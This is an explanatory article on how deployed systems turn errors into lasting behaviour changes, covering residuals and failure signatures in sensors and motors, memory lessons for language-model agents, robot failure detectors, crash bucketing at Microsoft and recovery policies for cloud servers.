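# Learning from failures in deployed AI systems: residuals, failure signatures and recovery rules

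## How an error can change what a system does next

A deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from failure when an error in one run changes what the system does in a later run. Most errors don't have this effect, as when a program crashes, somebody restarts it, and it crashes at the same point the next week. For a later run to go differently, something has to persist after the first crash, such as a log entry, a repair procedure, a sentence of advice, a retrained model or a new line of code. Engineers have built ways to do this for industrial sensors, cloud servers, robots, driverless taxis and payment-fraud filters, and more recently for programs that run on language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots.

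Turning an error into changed behaviour takes six steps. A person or a program has to detect the error, attribute it to a cause, generalise from it to a class of cases, store the resulting rule, trigger the rule when a case of that class comes up, and retire it when it stops being useful. Software can carry out all six steps, or an engineer can do most of them by hand. Retirement is the easiest to leave out, because nothing visibly breaks when a rule becomes obsolete.

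### Residuals, signatures and rules

Much of the vocabulary comes from control engineering, the discipline of keeping machines and industrial processes within their intended limits. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary hosted by the field's international federation, IFAC, defines a residual as a fault indicator based on the difference between measurements and a model's computations. If the model of a boiler predicts 80 degrees and the thermometer reads 86, the residual is six degrees.

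The glossary distinguishes a residual from an "error", which it defines as a deviation from the true or correct value. When the residual is six degrees, the boiler may really be at 86 degrees because a valve has stuck, it may be at 80 with a faulty thermometer, or it may be healthy and the model out of date. The residual is the same in all three cases, so it shows that something deserves attention but doesn't identify the cause.

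In the same glossary, a symptom is a change of an observable quantity from normal behaviour. Several symptoms that recur together form a failure signature, a pattern by which a person or program identifies a recurring failure. A recovery rule links a signature to an action meant to restore normal operation, such as restarting a pump when its current drops while the temperature climbs. A protective rule makes a system avoid or block something that went wrong before, such as running the pump above 90 per cent of its rated speed. The result of a recovery rule can be observed, since the pump either restarts or does not, but it is much harder to tell whether something a protective rule prevented would have gone wrong. Both kinds of rule have a scope, the set of situations in which they apply.

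Control engineers also use "failure" in a strict sense, which IFAC limits to a permanent interruption of a system's ability to do its job. Language model researchers use the word more loosely, for any run or part of a run that goes wrong.

### Agents and their runs

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools or an environment. A surrounding program gives the model a task, carries out the action it selects (a search, a click, a command), returns the result as text and prompts the model for the next action. The agent's trajectory is the record of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run. The model's context is the text it has when it chooses its next step.

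By default, the context is lost when the run ends. Every session of Claude Code, a programming agent, starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. An agent that discovers on Monday that a command fails will try it again on Tuesday unless somebody retrains the model or supplies the finding from outside. Memory means records or lessons kept outside the model and supplied to it in later runs. A lesson is guidance derived from past runs and stored for later use.

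Online shopping is a popular setting for these experiments because the tasks are easy to understand and mistakes do little harm. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, an agent receives a written request and has to buy an item with the right attributes and options at an acceptable price. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed the agent 20 steps per purchase, so three wasted searches use up 15 per cent of them.

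### Six steps from an empty page to a rule

Suppose a customer of such a store wants a navy waterproof jacket in medium for under 60 dollars. The agent searches for "men's navy waterproof hooded commuter jacket medium" and gets no results. It swaps two words and gets another empty page, then a third. An obvious lesson is "if repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query", an example given in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Sentry is a program that watches an agent at work and steps in when the agent gets stuck.

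The system must first detect the failure, which requires a threshold. One empty results page is weak evidence, since stores do not stock everything, so a detector that fires after one will interrupt many healthy runs. Waiting for ten will let a failing run use up half its budget. Three empty pages in a row, from searches with nearly the same words, make a reasonable failure signature.

Attribution means judging which decision or condition caused the failure. The agent may have put too many words in the query, the store may have no such jacket, a price filter from an earlier search may still be on, or the search service may be down. All four produce the same empty page, but some quick tests can separate them. For example, if a search for "shirt" also returns nothing, the wording of the jacket query is probably not the problem. In our example, the agent drops "hooded commuter" and 40 jackets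 appear, which suggests that the long query caused the failure.

To generalise, somebody (or the model itself) has to decide which features of the episode mattered. The resulting rule can easily be too narrow or too broad. "If 'navy waterproof hooded commuter jacket' returns nothing, search for 'navy waterproof jacket'" is true but nearly useless, because it applies only when another customer asks for the same jacket. "Always broaden the query" is too broad. If a customer asks for waterproof boots in size 9 and the first search finds exactly those, an agent following this rule would still remove "waterproof" and "size 9", turning a successful search into a failed one that returns several thousand boots.

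A usable version states when it applies: "If three searches in a row return nothing relevant, and other searches work, remove one descriptive word, keep the type of product, and search again. Check the removed requirement on the product page before buying." The final check matters because the customer still wants a navy jacket, even when the agent searches more broadly. Ji and colleagues prompt a model to write entries of this kind, specific enough to help with a similar failure but not so narrow that they fit only the original run.

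Storing the sentence alone would lose information. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) represents a memory item as a triple, *m* = (*v*, *e*, Ω), where *v* is the retained knowledge, *e* the evidence for it and Ω the conditions under which it applies. In the jacket example, *v* is the advice to broaden the search, *e* is the record of three empty searches and a fourth that worked, and Ω is the clause that begins with "if". The evidence makes it possible to check later whether the advice had a good basis, and the conditions keep the advice from becoming "always broaden".

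A stored rule has no effect until something triggers it. The simplest approach is to put every lesson in the context at the start of every run and let the model judge at each step which ones apply. The alternative is to add each lesson only when its condition holds. Anthropic's Claude Code supports both. It loads general instruction files at the start of a session, and it can wait to load a rule that concerns only certain files until the agent opens one of them. For the shopping agent, a small program could count empty pages and insert the advice after the third.

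Then the store replaces its search engine with one that ignores surplus words. The advice to broaden is now useless or even harmful, because it makes the agent drop words that the new engine could have used. Someone has to notice this and remove the advice. Anthropic recommends reviewing instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting entries, and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

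### Four places to keep a lesson

The same lesson can be stored in a model's weights, in memory text, in program code or in a procedure that people follow. Where it is stored determines how easily people can later read or remove it.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. To put the jacket lesson there, engineers would train the model further on runs in which the agent broadened its query at the right moment. The lesson then takes up no room in the context and needs no lookup. But it isn't written down anywhere that an engineer can read it, so finding out whether the model has learned it, and in which situations the model applies it, means testing the model on many searches. To undo the lesson, the engineer can train the model again or restore an earlier copy, which also discards whatever else the model has learned since. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026)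 describes a similar trade-off, in which memory in weights saves text and time but is less transparent and harder to edit, and each new item requires another update of the weights.

With memory text, by contrast, anyone can open the file, read "broaden the query" and delete it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, stresses that people can trace a decision back to particular entries in this kind of memory, and that adding entries does not overwrite old abilities, as further training can. The weakness is that the model is not guaranteed to follow the text. Anthropic describes its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", which the model reads and usually follows.

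Program code removes that doubt. Claude Code has hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points whatever the model does, and a store could use the same idea to shorten any query after three empty pages. Engineers can read the code, test it and restore the previous version. But the code runs without case-by-case judgement, so if its condition is slightly wrong, it will repeat the error every time, for every customer. This is one reason to start with text and move to code later. *Metis* (2026) treats text as the low-commitment form and turns a plan into a callable tool only after the plan has recurred and passed validation.

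A human procedure might require the agent to hand the customer over to a member of staff after three empty searches, so that the staff member can check the catalogue. The procedure is easy to read and rewrite in the manual, but a manager can learn whether staff follow it only by watching them or going through their records, and old habits tend to persist after the procedure changes. However, a person can notice when a case is not the kind the procedure was written for.

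Lessons also move between these places. *ENGRAM* (2026) moves an agent's experience from external memory into weights. This requires deciding when a record should enter training and when it is safe to delete the original, which is the only copy a person can read.

### Repairing one failure and preventing the next

When the agent drops two words and the jackets appear, it has repaired the failure that occurred. It has prevented future failures only if the lesson also helps with the next customer, who wants a lamp. Rerunning the failed task successfully can look convincing, but it doesn't show prevention, because the narrow rule with the product name in it would also pass that test.

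Zhao and colleagues therefore measure repair and prevention separately. To measure repair, they give the agent one more attempt at the task it failed, with its memory as it was right after the lesson was added. To measure prevention, they test whether the lessons transfer to held-out tasks, which they set aside before the learning starts. They freeze the agent's memory during this test so that it can't learn from the held-out tasks.

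Both measurements need a verifier, a check of whether a run or a repair succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, and its verifiers can be programs, other models or people. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The same confusion can arise with the shopping agent. If the verifier checks only that the results page is no longer empty, it will accept a search for "clothes". Checking whether the customer got a navy jacket in medium for under 60 dollars avoids this mistake, but that check has to wait until the end of the purchase, when many other decisions have also affected the result.

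### Mistaken cause, wrong scope, entrenchment

In the example of the three empty pages, if the search service really was down for a minute, it may have come back just as the agent broadened its query, and jackets then appeared. The repair would pass any reasonable check, and the lesson would go into memory as a successful one, but it would record a mistaken cause because the long query had nothing to do with the failure. A good outcome after a change is some evidence that the agent identified the right cause, but only a comparison, such as running the original long query again, would have revealed the coincidence.

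A rule can also identify the right cause but have the wrong scope, as the bare "always broaden" did. Models tend to drop a rule's condition in the same way when they condense a run into advice. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to go back before it could start a new search. Its stored lesson turned that sound observation into a rule to always go back from a results page.

Entrenchment occurs when a mistaken rule persists because nothing in normal operation corrects it. Suppose the agent had blamed the colour filter for the empty pages and stored a protective rule against using it. The agent would then make every later purchase without the filter, a little more slowly than necessary, and would never see evidence that the filter wasn't the cause. A mistaken recovery rule, by contrast, keeps producing actions that can visibly fail. The rule against the filter would stay until someone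 deleted it, let it expire or had the agent try the filter again.

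## Detecting and identifying faults from residuals

Fault detection and attribution are easiest to understand in a machine, where the symptoms are numbers and an engineer can work out in advance how each fault should affect them. For example, suppose a boiler has three thermometers, A, B and C, side by side in the same water. Nobody knows the true temperature, so a single reading can't show that its thermometer is wrong. But the three readings should agree, and subtracting one from another shows whether they do.

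### Three sensors and three differences

The residuals are A−B, B−C and A−C, with each sensor serving as the model for another. Suppose the water is at 80 degrees, B and C read 80, and A reads 86. The residuals are then 6, 0 and 6. Writing 1 for a residual that is clearly different from zero and 0 for one that isn't gives the signature (1,0,1). The same subtraction for the other cases fills a signature table:

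| Fault | A−B | B−C | A−C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same error in all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faulty sensor changes the two residuals that include its reading and leaves the third at zero, so we can identify the faulty sensor by which residual is zero. With only two thermometers, A−B would show that they disagree but not which one was wrong.

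Comparing the thermometers misses the fault in the last row. If limescale coats all three and each reads 6 degrees low, every difference is still zero, so the operator sees no sign of a fault. Adding a fourth thermometer to the same water would not help, because it would collect the same limescale.

The problem is worse if the limescale coats only A and B. Both now read 74, C correctly reads 80, and the residuals are 0, −6 and −6. Because the table covers only single faults, these residuals match the signature of a fault in C, the only healthy sensor. A control program that responds by ignoring C will then compare A with B, find that they agree, and raise no further alarm, because it has no other reading that could expose the mistake.

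### Where to put the threshold

Judging whether a residual is clearly different from zero requires a numerical threshold, because real readings fluctuate. Suppose the noise in each thermometer is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The variances of two independent readings add, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 degrees.

A common choice is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, here 4.24 degrees. A healthy residual falls outside that range in 0.27 per cent of checks. At one independent check a second, or 86,400 a day, each residual produces about 233 false alarms a day. If a thermometer fails once a year, that is some 85,000 false alarms for every true one, and operators will stop responding long before the true one occurs.

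With a threshold of five standard deviations, 7.07 degrees, each residual gives about one false alarm in 20 days, but the checks miss more faults. When A has a bias of 6 degrees, A−B fluctuates around 6 instead of 0. It exceeds 4.24 in about 89 per cent of single checks, but it exceeds 7.07 in only about 22 per cent, when the noise adds enough to the bias.

Identifying the sensor is harder still, because (1,0,1) requires A−B and A−C to cross the threshold in the same check. Both residuals contain A's noise, so they tend to rise and fall together. The full signature appears in about 82 per cent of checks at the lower threshold and 10 per cent at the higher one. In many of the remaining checks, only one residual crosses, giving a pattern such as (1,0,0) that matches no row of the table. This is a practical problem with reducing symptoms to ones and zeros. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault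 Detection and Diagnosis*, reports that strictly binary diagnosis has not been successful, because faults and symptoms vary continuously, and he favours methods that account for their size.

Checking repeatedly also helps, because a lasting bias of 6 degrees has about a 92 per cent chance of crossing even the higher threshold at least once in ten checks. Averaging works better. The mean of ten successive residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.45 degrees, so a threshold of 3 degrees is almost seven standard deviations from both the healthy value of 0 and the faulty value of 6. False alarms and misses practically disappear, but detection is delayed by ten seconds. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from one second to the next. If a cold draught disturbs thermometer A for a minute, all ten readings contain the same error and averaging does not remove it.

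### A model in place of the spare sensors

Installing three copies of a sensor is expensive, and all three are exposed to the same conditions. *Quantitative Fault Models* contrasts this hardware redundancy with analytical redundancy, which checks measurements using mathematical relations between different measured quantities. Two early surveys cover these methods, Gertler's *Survey of model-based failure detection and isolation in complex plants* (1988) and Frank's *Fault diagnosis in dynamic systems using analytical and knowledge-based redundancy* (1990).

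In the boiler, a model could predict the water temperature from the fuel burned and the water flowing through, and the residual is the observed temperature minus the predicted one. An alarm set at 95 degrees detects only a large change, whereas this residual can reveal that water at 80 degrees should be at 74. It can also expose the limescale on all three thermometers, because the limescale doesn't affect the fuel gauge.

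Isermann describes a worked case from passenger aircraft, where an electric motor opens and closes the valve that regulates cabin pressure. A second motor stands by, so the control program has to find out when the first one is faulty. Sensors measure the motor's voltage, current and speed and the position of the valve flap. Physics links these readings, and the engineers turned the links into four residuals:

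- *r*₁ is the measured voltage minus the voltage that the current and speed imply.
- *r*₂ is the torque that the current should produce minus the torque needed to accelerate the motor, overcome friction and hold the flap in place.
- *r*₃ combines the electrical and mechanical equations so that the current drops out.
- *r*₄ is the flap position minus the position implied by the motor shaft and the gears, with the shaft sensor assumed correct.

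These are structured residuals, which means that the designer has chosen each one so that a particular measurement has no effect on it. The voltage doesn't enter *r*₂, the current doesn't enter *r*₃ and the flap position doesn't enter *r*₁. For a constant error in one reading, the equations give a signature table like the boiler's:

| Faulty reading | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₃ | *r*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
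| Voltage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flap position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two faults are isolable, meaning that engineers can use the residuals to tell them apart, when their signatures differ. These three faults are isolable, but a constant error in the speed reading disturbs only *r*₁ and *r*₃, just as a voltage error does, unless it reverses the apparent direction of rotation. The mechanical equation uses acceleration, which a constant speed error doesn't change. No choice of threshold can separate these two faults, so the engineers would need other evidence, such as a speed calculated from the shaft position.

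Faults with different signatures can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In the aircraft motor, a rise in electrical resistance and an error in the voltage reading differ in only one symptom, which Isermann, using Gertler's term, calls "weakly isolating". If noise hides that symptom, the diagnosis is wrong. The engineers could distinguish ten faults after feeding eight symptoms into a diagnosis program that used the symptoms' sizes. Isermann suggests briefly applying a test signal to the motor when the voltage is nearly constant and the readings carry little information, which serves the same purpose as the shopping agent's search for "shirt".

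### Model error and faults missing from the table

A residual that comes from an inaccurate model can change with the machine's load. Suppose the motor model assumes a resistance of 1 ohm, but the warm winding has 1.1. Even with no fault, *r*₁ then differs from zero by 0.1 volts at 1 ampere and by 0.5 volts at 5 amperes. A threshold set while the motor idles will produce false alarms under load, and one wide enough for full load will hide small faults at lighter loads.

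Isermann addresses this by estimating the resistance and similar quantities from operating data and treating changes in the estimates as further symptoms. Tracking these changes matters because, if the program only updated its model to fit the latest readings, a slowly failing winding would shift the estimate a little each day while the residual stayed near zero.

Any large enough departure from the model will usually move some residual, so a program can detect faults that aren't in its table, but it can't identify them. If an unlisted fault produces a new pattern, the program can at least report that the pattern matches no listed fault. But an unlisted fault may also produce the signature of a listed one, as the two coated thermometers did, and a recovery rule attached to that signature will then repair the wrong part.

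### Residuals for a robot without equations

A robot that folds a rope into a pretzel is controlled by a policy, a neural network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and joint positions into movements. No equations like the motor's predict what the camera should show twelve seconds into a successful fold. Researchers therefore look for numbers that stay low while a policy is succeeding and rise when it is about to fail.

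Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use two signals in a detector called FIPER. The first is almost literally a residual. They train one network to reproduce the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match for familiar scenes but differ more for unfamiliar ones, because the trained network was not trained on them. The random network's output is meaningless in itself, and only the size of the error matters, as a measure of novelty.

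The second number measures the policy's indecision. At each moment, the detector samples a batch of possible next movements from the policy and calculates their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread over the possibilities. Variance would be misleading because a policy that could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right will produce widely separated movements, even though each belongs to a clear plan.

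FIPER adds up each number over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. The two threshold tests form a two-column signature table. The policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene when its plan is clear (1,0), and brief indecision in a familiar scene (0,1) also occurs in successful runs, so only (1,1) counts as a failure. Averaged over five tasks, this rule flagged 91 per cent of failed runs, but also 35 per cent of successful ones. When either number alone could trigger the alarm, the detector caught practically every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successful runs, making it nearly useless for most purposes. The window helps for the same reason that averaging does in the boiler example. When Römer and colleagues applied the novelty score to single moments, it flagged most successful runs.

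### Calibrating on successful runs

The thermometer thresholds came from a normal distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of a robot's failure scores, and deliberately causing failures can damage the robot, so these detectors commonly use conformal prediction to set their thresholds from successful runs alone.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores. This 5 per cent chance applies to the whole run rather than to each check, so false alarms don't add up over repeated checks within a run, as they did for the boiler with its 233 false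 alarms a day. If a robot completes 500 good runs a day, false alarms would still interrupt about 25 of them.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could swap places without changing the statistics. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several reasons this doesn't strictly hold in deployment, including hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave. Shortcuts in the calculation can also weaken the guarantee. The detector *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) skips the small-sample correction and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate. Because calibration uses no failed runs, the method doesn't guarantee how many failures a detector will catch.

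FIPER's 35 per cent false-alarm rate comes from the type of threshold that performed best overall, which the guarantee does not cover. A type that the guarantee does cover cut false alarms to 16 per cent, but detection also fell, from 91 to 72 per cent. Even 16 per cent is well above the 1 to 10 per cent that the researchers had specified. This is probably partly because the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, and the tests included altered conditions, such as different block sizes and rope positions.

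### Results on unseen tasks

Those alterations were to tasks already familiar to the policy and the detector. Vision-language-action models are more general policies that accept instructions such as "put the carrot and the ball in the bowl", and people will give them tasks that are new to both the policy and its detector. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a detector for these models, reports that their success rates fall from 80–90 per cent on familiar tasks to 30–60 per cent on new ones. Novelty is a poor sign of failure here because every new task looks novel, including the ones the robot can do.

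SAFE instead takes the numbers in the policy's last internal layer, just before the policy converts them into movements. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns them into a failure score. SAFE does not subtract a prediction from an observation, so its nearest equivalent to a residual is the amount by which the score exceeds its usual course in successful runs. The threshold follows that course, with a margin set by conformal prediction. The researchers calibrated it only on tasks they also used to train the detector.

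The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 50. In simulation, the version of SAFE that did better on unseen tasks averaged 78 on them, compared with 74 for the best competing method. It averaged 81 on familiar tasks. On a real robot arm, with 3 of 13 tasks held out, the same version scored 87 on familiar tasks and 64 on unseen ones. At 64, the successful run gets the higher score in roughly one pair out of three, which is too often for an operator to rely on the scores. The researchers suspect that failures in their more varied real-world tasks had less in common.

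In SAFE's tests, false alarms on unseen tasks stayed close to the chosen rate on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. An engineer who sets a rate of 5 per cent on familiar tasks therefore can't count on it for new ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of successful runs followed a similar course on seen and unseen tasks, and concluded that thresholds transfer well in practice. That may be true of its detector, but SAFE's results are a good reason to measure the false alarm rate again for each new set of tasks. SAFE's simulated tests also left most tasks available for training. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a harder split, training on three tasks and evaluating on seven unseen ones.

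Differences in run length can distort these comparisons. In one of the simulators, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds but otherwise continues to the time limit, so failed runs are longer. A detector that only counted seconds would get a perfect score. SAFE cuts all runs of the same task to the same length for its ROC-AUC comparison. Römer and colleagues found that an older method, which accumulates its score over the whole run, owed much of its success to failed runs being longer.

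A single failure score also does little to identify the cause of a failure. It doesn't distinguish a dropped pot from a frozen arm, so somebody still has to watch the recording before the failure can become useful training data.

In SAFE's tests every run continued to its end, so the researchers knew which alarms were false. When a deployed robot stops at each alarm, no one learns whether the run would have succeeded, and this can distort later calibration. Suppose an engineer repeats the 19-run procedure every month with runs that the robot completed. Those runs all stayed below the old threshold, or the robot would have stopped, so the new threshold must be lower. It falls again the next month, and the robot interrupts more and more good runs. To prevent this, the engineer has to let some flagged runs continue under supervision and include the successful ones in the calibration set.

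## Choosing repairs for failing cloud servers

Operators often have to repair a cloud server before they know what went wrong. The server may be running programs for a dozen customers when it stops responding, and finding the root cause can take hours or even days, according to *Deoxys* (2024), which describes a system for choosing server repairs. Operators can act without a diagnosis because failures recur. If a restart fixed forty servers with the same symptoms last week, it will probably fix the next one. Large services therefore group failures by signature and attach a repair to each group.

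### How Microsoft grouped crashes

Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft started in 1999, collected crash reports from about a billion personal computers. When a program crashed, the computer made a label from the program's name, the component that was running and the position of the failing instruction within that component. The service put reports with the same label into one group, called a bucket. Most reports contained only the label and raised the bucket's count by one. When programmers needed more detail, the service collected part of the memory contents from computers that later crashed in the same way.

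Once programmers had a fix, they linked the bucket to a web page with a patch or instructions, and the service directed later users with the same crash to that page. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, an account of the service's first ten years, reports that 47 per cent of crashes in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, led to an update or a workaround. That figure counts crashes for which users were directed to a fix, so it doesn't show how many crashes stopped. Programmers could check whether crashes were falling by watching the number of reports in the bucket. In February 2007, malware that crashed the Windows desktop in an endless loop was generating almost 1.2 million reports a day. Three days after Microsoft released a fix, the daily count was below 100,000.

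Ideally, each bucket would contain all the reports of one bug and no others, but Microsoft knew of no method that achieves this. Reports of one bug can be split across several buckets, for instance when the bug damages memory and the program crashes wherever it next uses the damaged part. In an internal preview of Office 2010, about 31 per cent of PowerPoint's reports were in a bucket other than the main one for their bug. Splitting makes a bug look rarer than it is, so programmers who start with the largest buckets reach it later. It can also leave a user without an existing fix because the fix is listed under a different bucket.

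When two bugs share a bucket, some users get the fix for the wrong bug. Microsoft's programmers expected to discover such mistakes eventually, because reports of the rarer bug would keep arriving after they had fixed the more common one. This is reasonable as long as somebody keeps tracking the number of reports.

A bucket of crash reports can be labelled with the wrong component even when a single bug caused them all. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events, but 96 per cent of the affected computers were running the same device driver from another company, far more than its market share would explain. The driver's maker then found a bug in it that corrupted memory. Tracing the crashes to the driver took a comparison with unaffected computers, because the label identified only where the damage had surfaced.

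### A cheap restart or an expensive replacement

The repairs attached to failure signatures on a server take very different amounts of time. *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*, by Shani and Meek, gives typical figures of 5 seconds to restart a single service, 10 minutes to reboot the machine and 2 hours to erase it and reinstall its software. Because the slower repairs take so much longer, it is often worth trying the quick one first even when it will probably fail.

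Suppose a server stops responding. A restart takes 10 minutes and works with probability *p*, while replacing the server takes 120 minutes and always works. If operators try one restart first, the average downtime is 10 + (1 − *p*) × 120 minutes. This is shorter than replacing the server immediately whenever *p* is above 10/120, or 8.3 per cent. If restarts work 45 per cent of the time, the average is 76 minutes.

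Whether to try a second restart depends on why the first one failed. Perhaps every server with this signature has the same fault, and each restart has a 45 per cent chance of clearing it. Or perhaps the signature mixes two faults. Half the servers have hung software, which each restart clears with a probability of 90 per cent, and the other half have a failing disk, which no restart can repair. The first restart works 45 per cent of the time in both cases, but the average downtime in minutes then develops differently:

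| Restarts before replacement | One fault | Two faults mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 76 | 76 |
| 2 | 51.8 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 80.6 |

If hung software were the only possible fault, the operator should keep restarting, but when the disk may also be bad, a failed restart is evidence that it is. Of 100 servers, 55 are still down after one restart, and only 5 of those have hung software, so a second restart has about an 8.2 per cent chance of working, just below the break-even point. The operator should therefore restart once and, if that fails, replace the hardware. *Cost-Based Automatic Recovery Policy in Data Centers* (Luo, 2011) builds this idea into a recovery program by lowering an action's estimated chance of success each time it fails. Halving the first restart's 45 per cent chance would be too small a reduction here, because the resulting 22.5 per cent would lead the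 program to try a second restart that isn't worth the time.

If a better signature could separate the two faults, the operator would restart the hung servers and immediately replace those with bad disks, which would reduce the average to about 66 minutes. The best order also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose programmers fix the bug behind most of the hangs, so that only 3 of every 53 failures are now hung software. Restarting first then takes about 124 minutes on average, compared with 120 for immediate replacement, so replacement becomes the better first step even though the failing servers show the same signature as before.

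### Learning from repair logs

A recovery policy assigns an action to each state that a machine can be in. Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues describe a Microsoft repair service with states such as "healthy", "probation" and "rebooted once". Their example policy does nothing to a machine on probation, reboots one that has already rebooted once, and calls an operator for a dead one. They studied three months of logs from about 2,000 machines. They judged a repair by whether the machine survived afterwards, which is stricter than checking whether it came back on.

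Experts wrote repair policies by hand, but Zhu and Yuan (2007) learned one from repair logs in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery*. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its choices according to the penalties or rewards that follow them. It usually has to try many actions, which is a problem in a data centre, where a bad choice can take customers offline.

Shani and Meek avoid this by learning only from the records of the existing policy. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state is the set of faults in the machine, which the program can't observe directly. It assigns a probability to each fault using messages from monitoring programs, which are sometimes wrong. The actions are increasingly powerful but slower repairs, ending with a call to a technician, who may take two weeks. After each failed repair the program updates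 its probabilities, as the operator above should after a failed restart.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a hand-written policy that tried each repair three times before moving to a more expensive one. They then learned a model from its logs and used it to compute a new policy. Across five simulated settings, the new policy reduced the average cost of recovery by 20 to 37 per cent. The gains may be smaller in a real data centre, because the simulated machines satisfied the model's assumptions, such as that a repair never creates a new fault.

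A simpler method, which chose the action with the lowest average cost after the same sequence of events in the logs, did much worse. In the largest setting, its recovery cost was nearly double that of the hand-written policy. The logs contained only the old policy's actions, so for many sequences there was little or no data to look up.

The records that do exist can also mislead. Suppose that reinstalling the software fixes every hung server and 20 per cent of those with a bad disk, perhaps because it avoids the damaged part. The old policy reinstalls only after three failed restarts, when almost every remaining server has a bad disk, so the logged success rate for reinstalling will be about 20 per cent. If servers were reinstalled before any restarts, with the original mix of faults, the rate would be 60 per cent. An engineer who compared the logged rate with the 45 per cent for restarting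 would wrongly conclude that reinstalling is less effective.

Shani and Meek assume that a repair can't fix a fault if the logs never show it doing so. This assumption is safe for the next server, since the program won't use an untried repair. But it also preserves the old policy's gaps, because the program will never test good repairs that the old policy missed.

### Experiments on live servers

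Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, deals with this by trying the alternatives on real servers. Its customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which servers will fail and experiments with different responses.

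Before the system could act on failure warnings, a prediction program gave one server a 70 per cent chance of failing. Nobody intervened, and 31 hours later the server crashed and took 17 customer virtual machines offline. A restart failed, and the virtual machines came back on another server after 74 minutes. Moving them before the crash could have avoided the outage.

Narya predicts failures using 51 hand-written rules and a model trained on past failures. One rule flags a server after repeated internal processor errors within 30 days. About 79 per cent of the servers Narya flagged had the suspected fault, and it caught about half of all failures of the kinds it looked for. Because about one flagged server in five was a false alarm, a drastic response to every warning would interrupt many customers unnecessarily.

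The available actions include doing nothing, closing the server to new virtual machines, moving the running ones elsewhere with only a brief pause, reloading the server's operating system while preserving their state, and shutting the server down for diagnosis. Narya compares fixed sequences of these, such as "close the server, move what you can, then send it for diagnosis". The cost of a sequence is the number of interruptions that customers suffer, including on the servers that receive the moved machines. Microsoft expresses interruptions as a yearly rate per 100 virtual machines:

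rate = interruptions ÷ total days of virtual machine operation × 365 × 100

For instance, five interruptions among 1,000 virtual machines in 30 days give a rate of about 6.

For each signature, Narya randomly assigns flagged servers to different sequences of actions and compares the interruptions that follow over 10 to 30 days. A server that triggers the same warning again gets the same sequence, because switching would mix the effects of the two sequences. Narya counts interruptions from the decision rather than from the start of the action. Otherwise, crashes that happened while a slow action was waiting to start would not be counted, and the slow action would look better than an instant one.

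In a random two-way test, half the servers keep getting the worse treatment until the test ends, so Narya can switch to a method called Thompson sampling. For each sequence, the program keeps a range of plausible costs, which is wide when it has little data. For each new case, it draws one value from every range and uses the sequence with the lowest draw. The sequence that looks best gets most of the cases, but the others still get some. Results count for less as they age and hardly count after about three months, so the program can send fewer cases to a sequence that has stopped working, without anyone having to delete it.

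Levy and colleagues estimate that in March 2020, Narya's experiments in production cut interruptions from the targeted hardware failures by 26 per cent compared with Microsoft's earlier fixed policy. Knowing the best action in advance would have cut them by 35 per cent. Because servers received actions at random, this is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, the estimate depends on what the old policy would have done. After a firmware update that summer, one rule began to flag many healthy servers, and the estimated savings jumped because the old policy would have handled those false alarms badly. The researchers corrected the figure, since engineers would probably have changed the old policy by then.

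One experiment involved a mixed signature like the one in our example. A certain cache error could come from broken hardware or from a fault that clears by itself, and the fixed policy sent every affected server for diagnosis. The alternative was to return the server to normal use after a waiting period. Once Microsoft applied this everywhere, it prevented half of the interruptions from this type of failure.

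In another experiment, reloading the operating system after disk controller errors had looked promising in an offline test but failed on all 51 live servers where it was tried, because they didn't pass the checks required before a reload. The researchers later simulated Thompson sampling on this case without its safeguards, such as a minimum amount of data before the algorithm takes control. In 27 per cent of runs, the algorithm settled almost entirely on one action, and in about a fifth of those runs that action was the ineffective reload.

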